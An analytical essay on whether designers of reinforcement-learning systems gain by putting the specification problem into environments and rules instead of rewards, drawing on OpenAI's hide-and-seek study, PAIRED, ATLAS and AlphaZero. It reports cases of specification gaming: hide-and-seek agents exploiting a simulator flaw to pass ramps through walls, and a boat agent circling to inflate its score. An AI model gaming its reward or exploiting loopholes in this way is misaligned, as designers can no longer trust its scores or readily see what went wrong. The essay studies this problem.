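Designers benefit from moving the specification problem from the reward to the environment and rules, even though someone still has to notice and repair each oversight, because agents can learn a lot from a simple reward. OpenAI gave its hide-and-seek agents a two-valued reward and one penalty, and they learned to build forts, use ramps and defend against ramps.

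The team also rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the researchers counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when the reward covered everything the agents could observe. Unlike competition, this method needed a person to choose the important features in advance.

But the gain was smaller than the videos suggest. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports five tests of whether the skills carried over to other tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of the tests than the two comparison agents. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter around a post a little more slowly than an agent with no previous training, even though they had spent millions of games building shelters.

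A more favourable view is that rules are easier than rewards to state, inspect and reuse. The evidence for reuse is good. PAIRED and ATLAS, published five years apart, both train agents in versions of the same simple grid world, and AutoDIME reuses hide-and-seek. If someone repairs a wall that ramps can pass through, every later user of that arena benefits, whatever reward they choose, but a penalty tuned for one racing game is unlikely to help anyone else.

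Some rules are easier to inspect than others. Anyone can read the rules of Go in a few minutes. Hide-and-seek also has short rules, but its agents learned from a physics simulator rather than from the rules as people would state them. In the simulator, walls were solid except when an agent pushed a ramp into a corner, and it would have been very hard to find that exception by reading the code.

That supports a third view, on which relocation makes errors harder to see. In a competitive game, the reward is a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong, because one team's gain is the other's loss. A flat average may mean that both teams are improving or that both are stuck. OpenAI's researchers had to watch the agents play, and they expect this to become impractical as environments grow. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* notes that building environments "is not easy" and that agents often find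 unintended ways to exploit them. The icy-road experiment is more worrying, because the driver had practised under the wrong conditions but did nothing strange that an observer could have noticed.

Ordinary rewards can hide errors too, as when the boat's score looked excellent while it was going in circles. But a designer who sees the boat circling knows to check the score. When an agent performs badly after training in an adaptive environment, the designer may have to check the physics, the permitted actions, the choice of tasks and how often each condition came up.

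The favourable view fits board games best. Players had looked for loopholes in chess and Go for centuries before DeepMind used them, so AlphaZero's designers started with well-tested rules. A newly built environment has had no such testing, and its first users should expect to find errors, as OpenAI did. Repairing it is worthwhile if many later projects use it. A team that builds an environment for a single task may do as much work as one that tunes a reward, and may have more places to search when the agent misbehaves.
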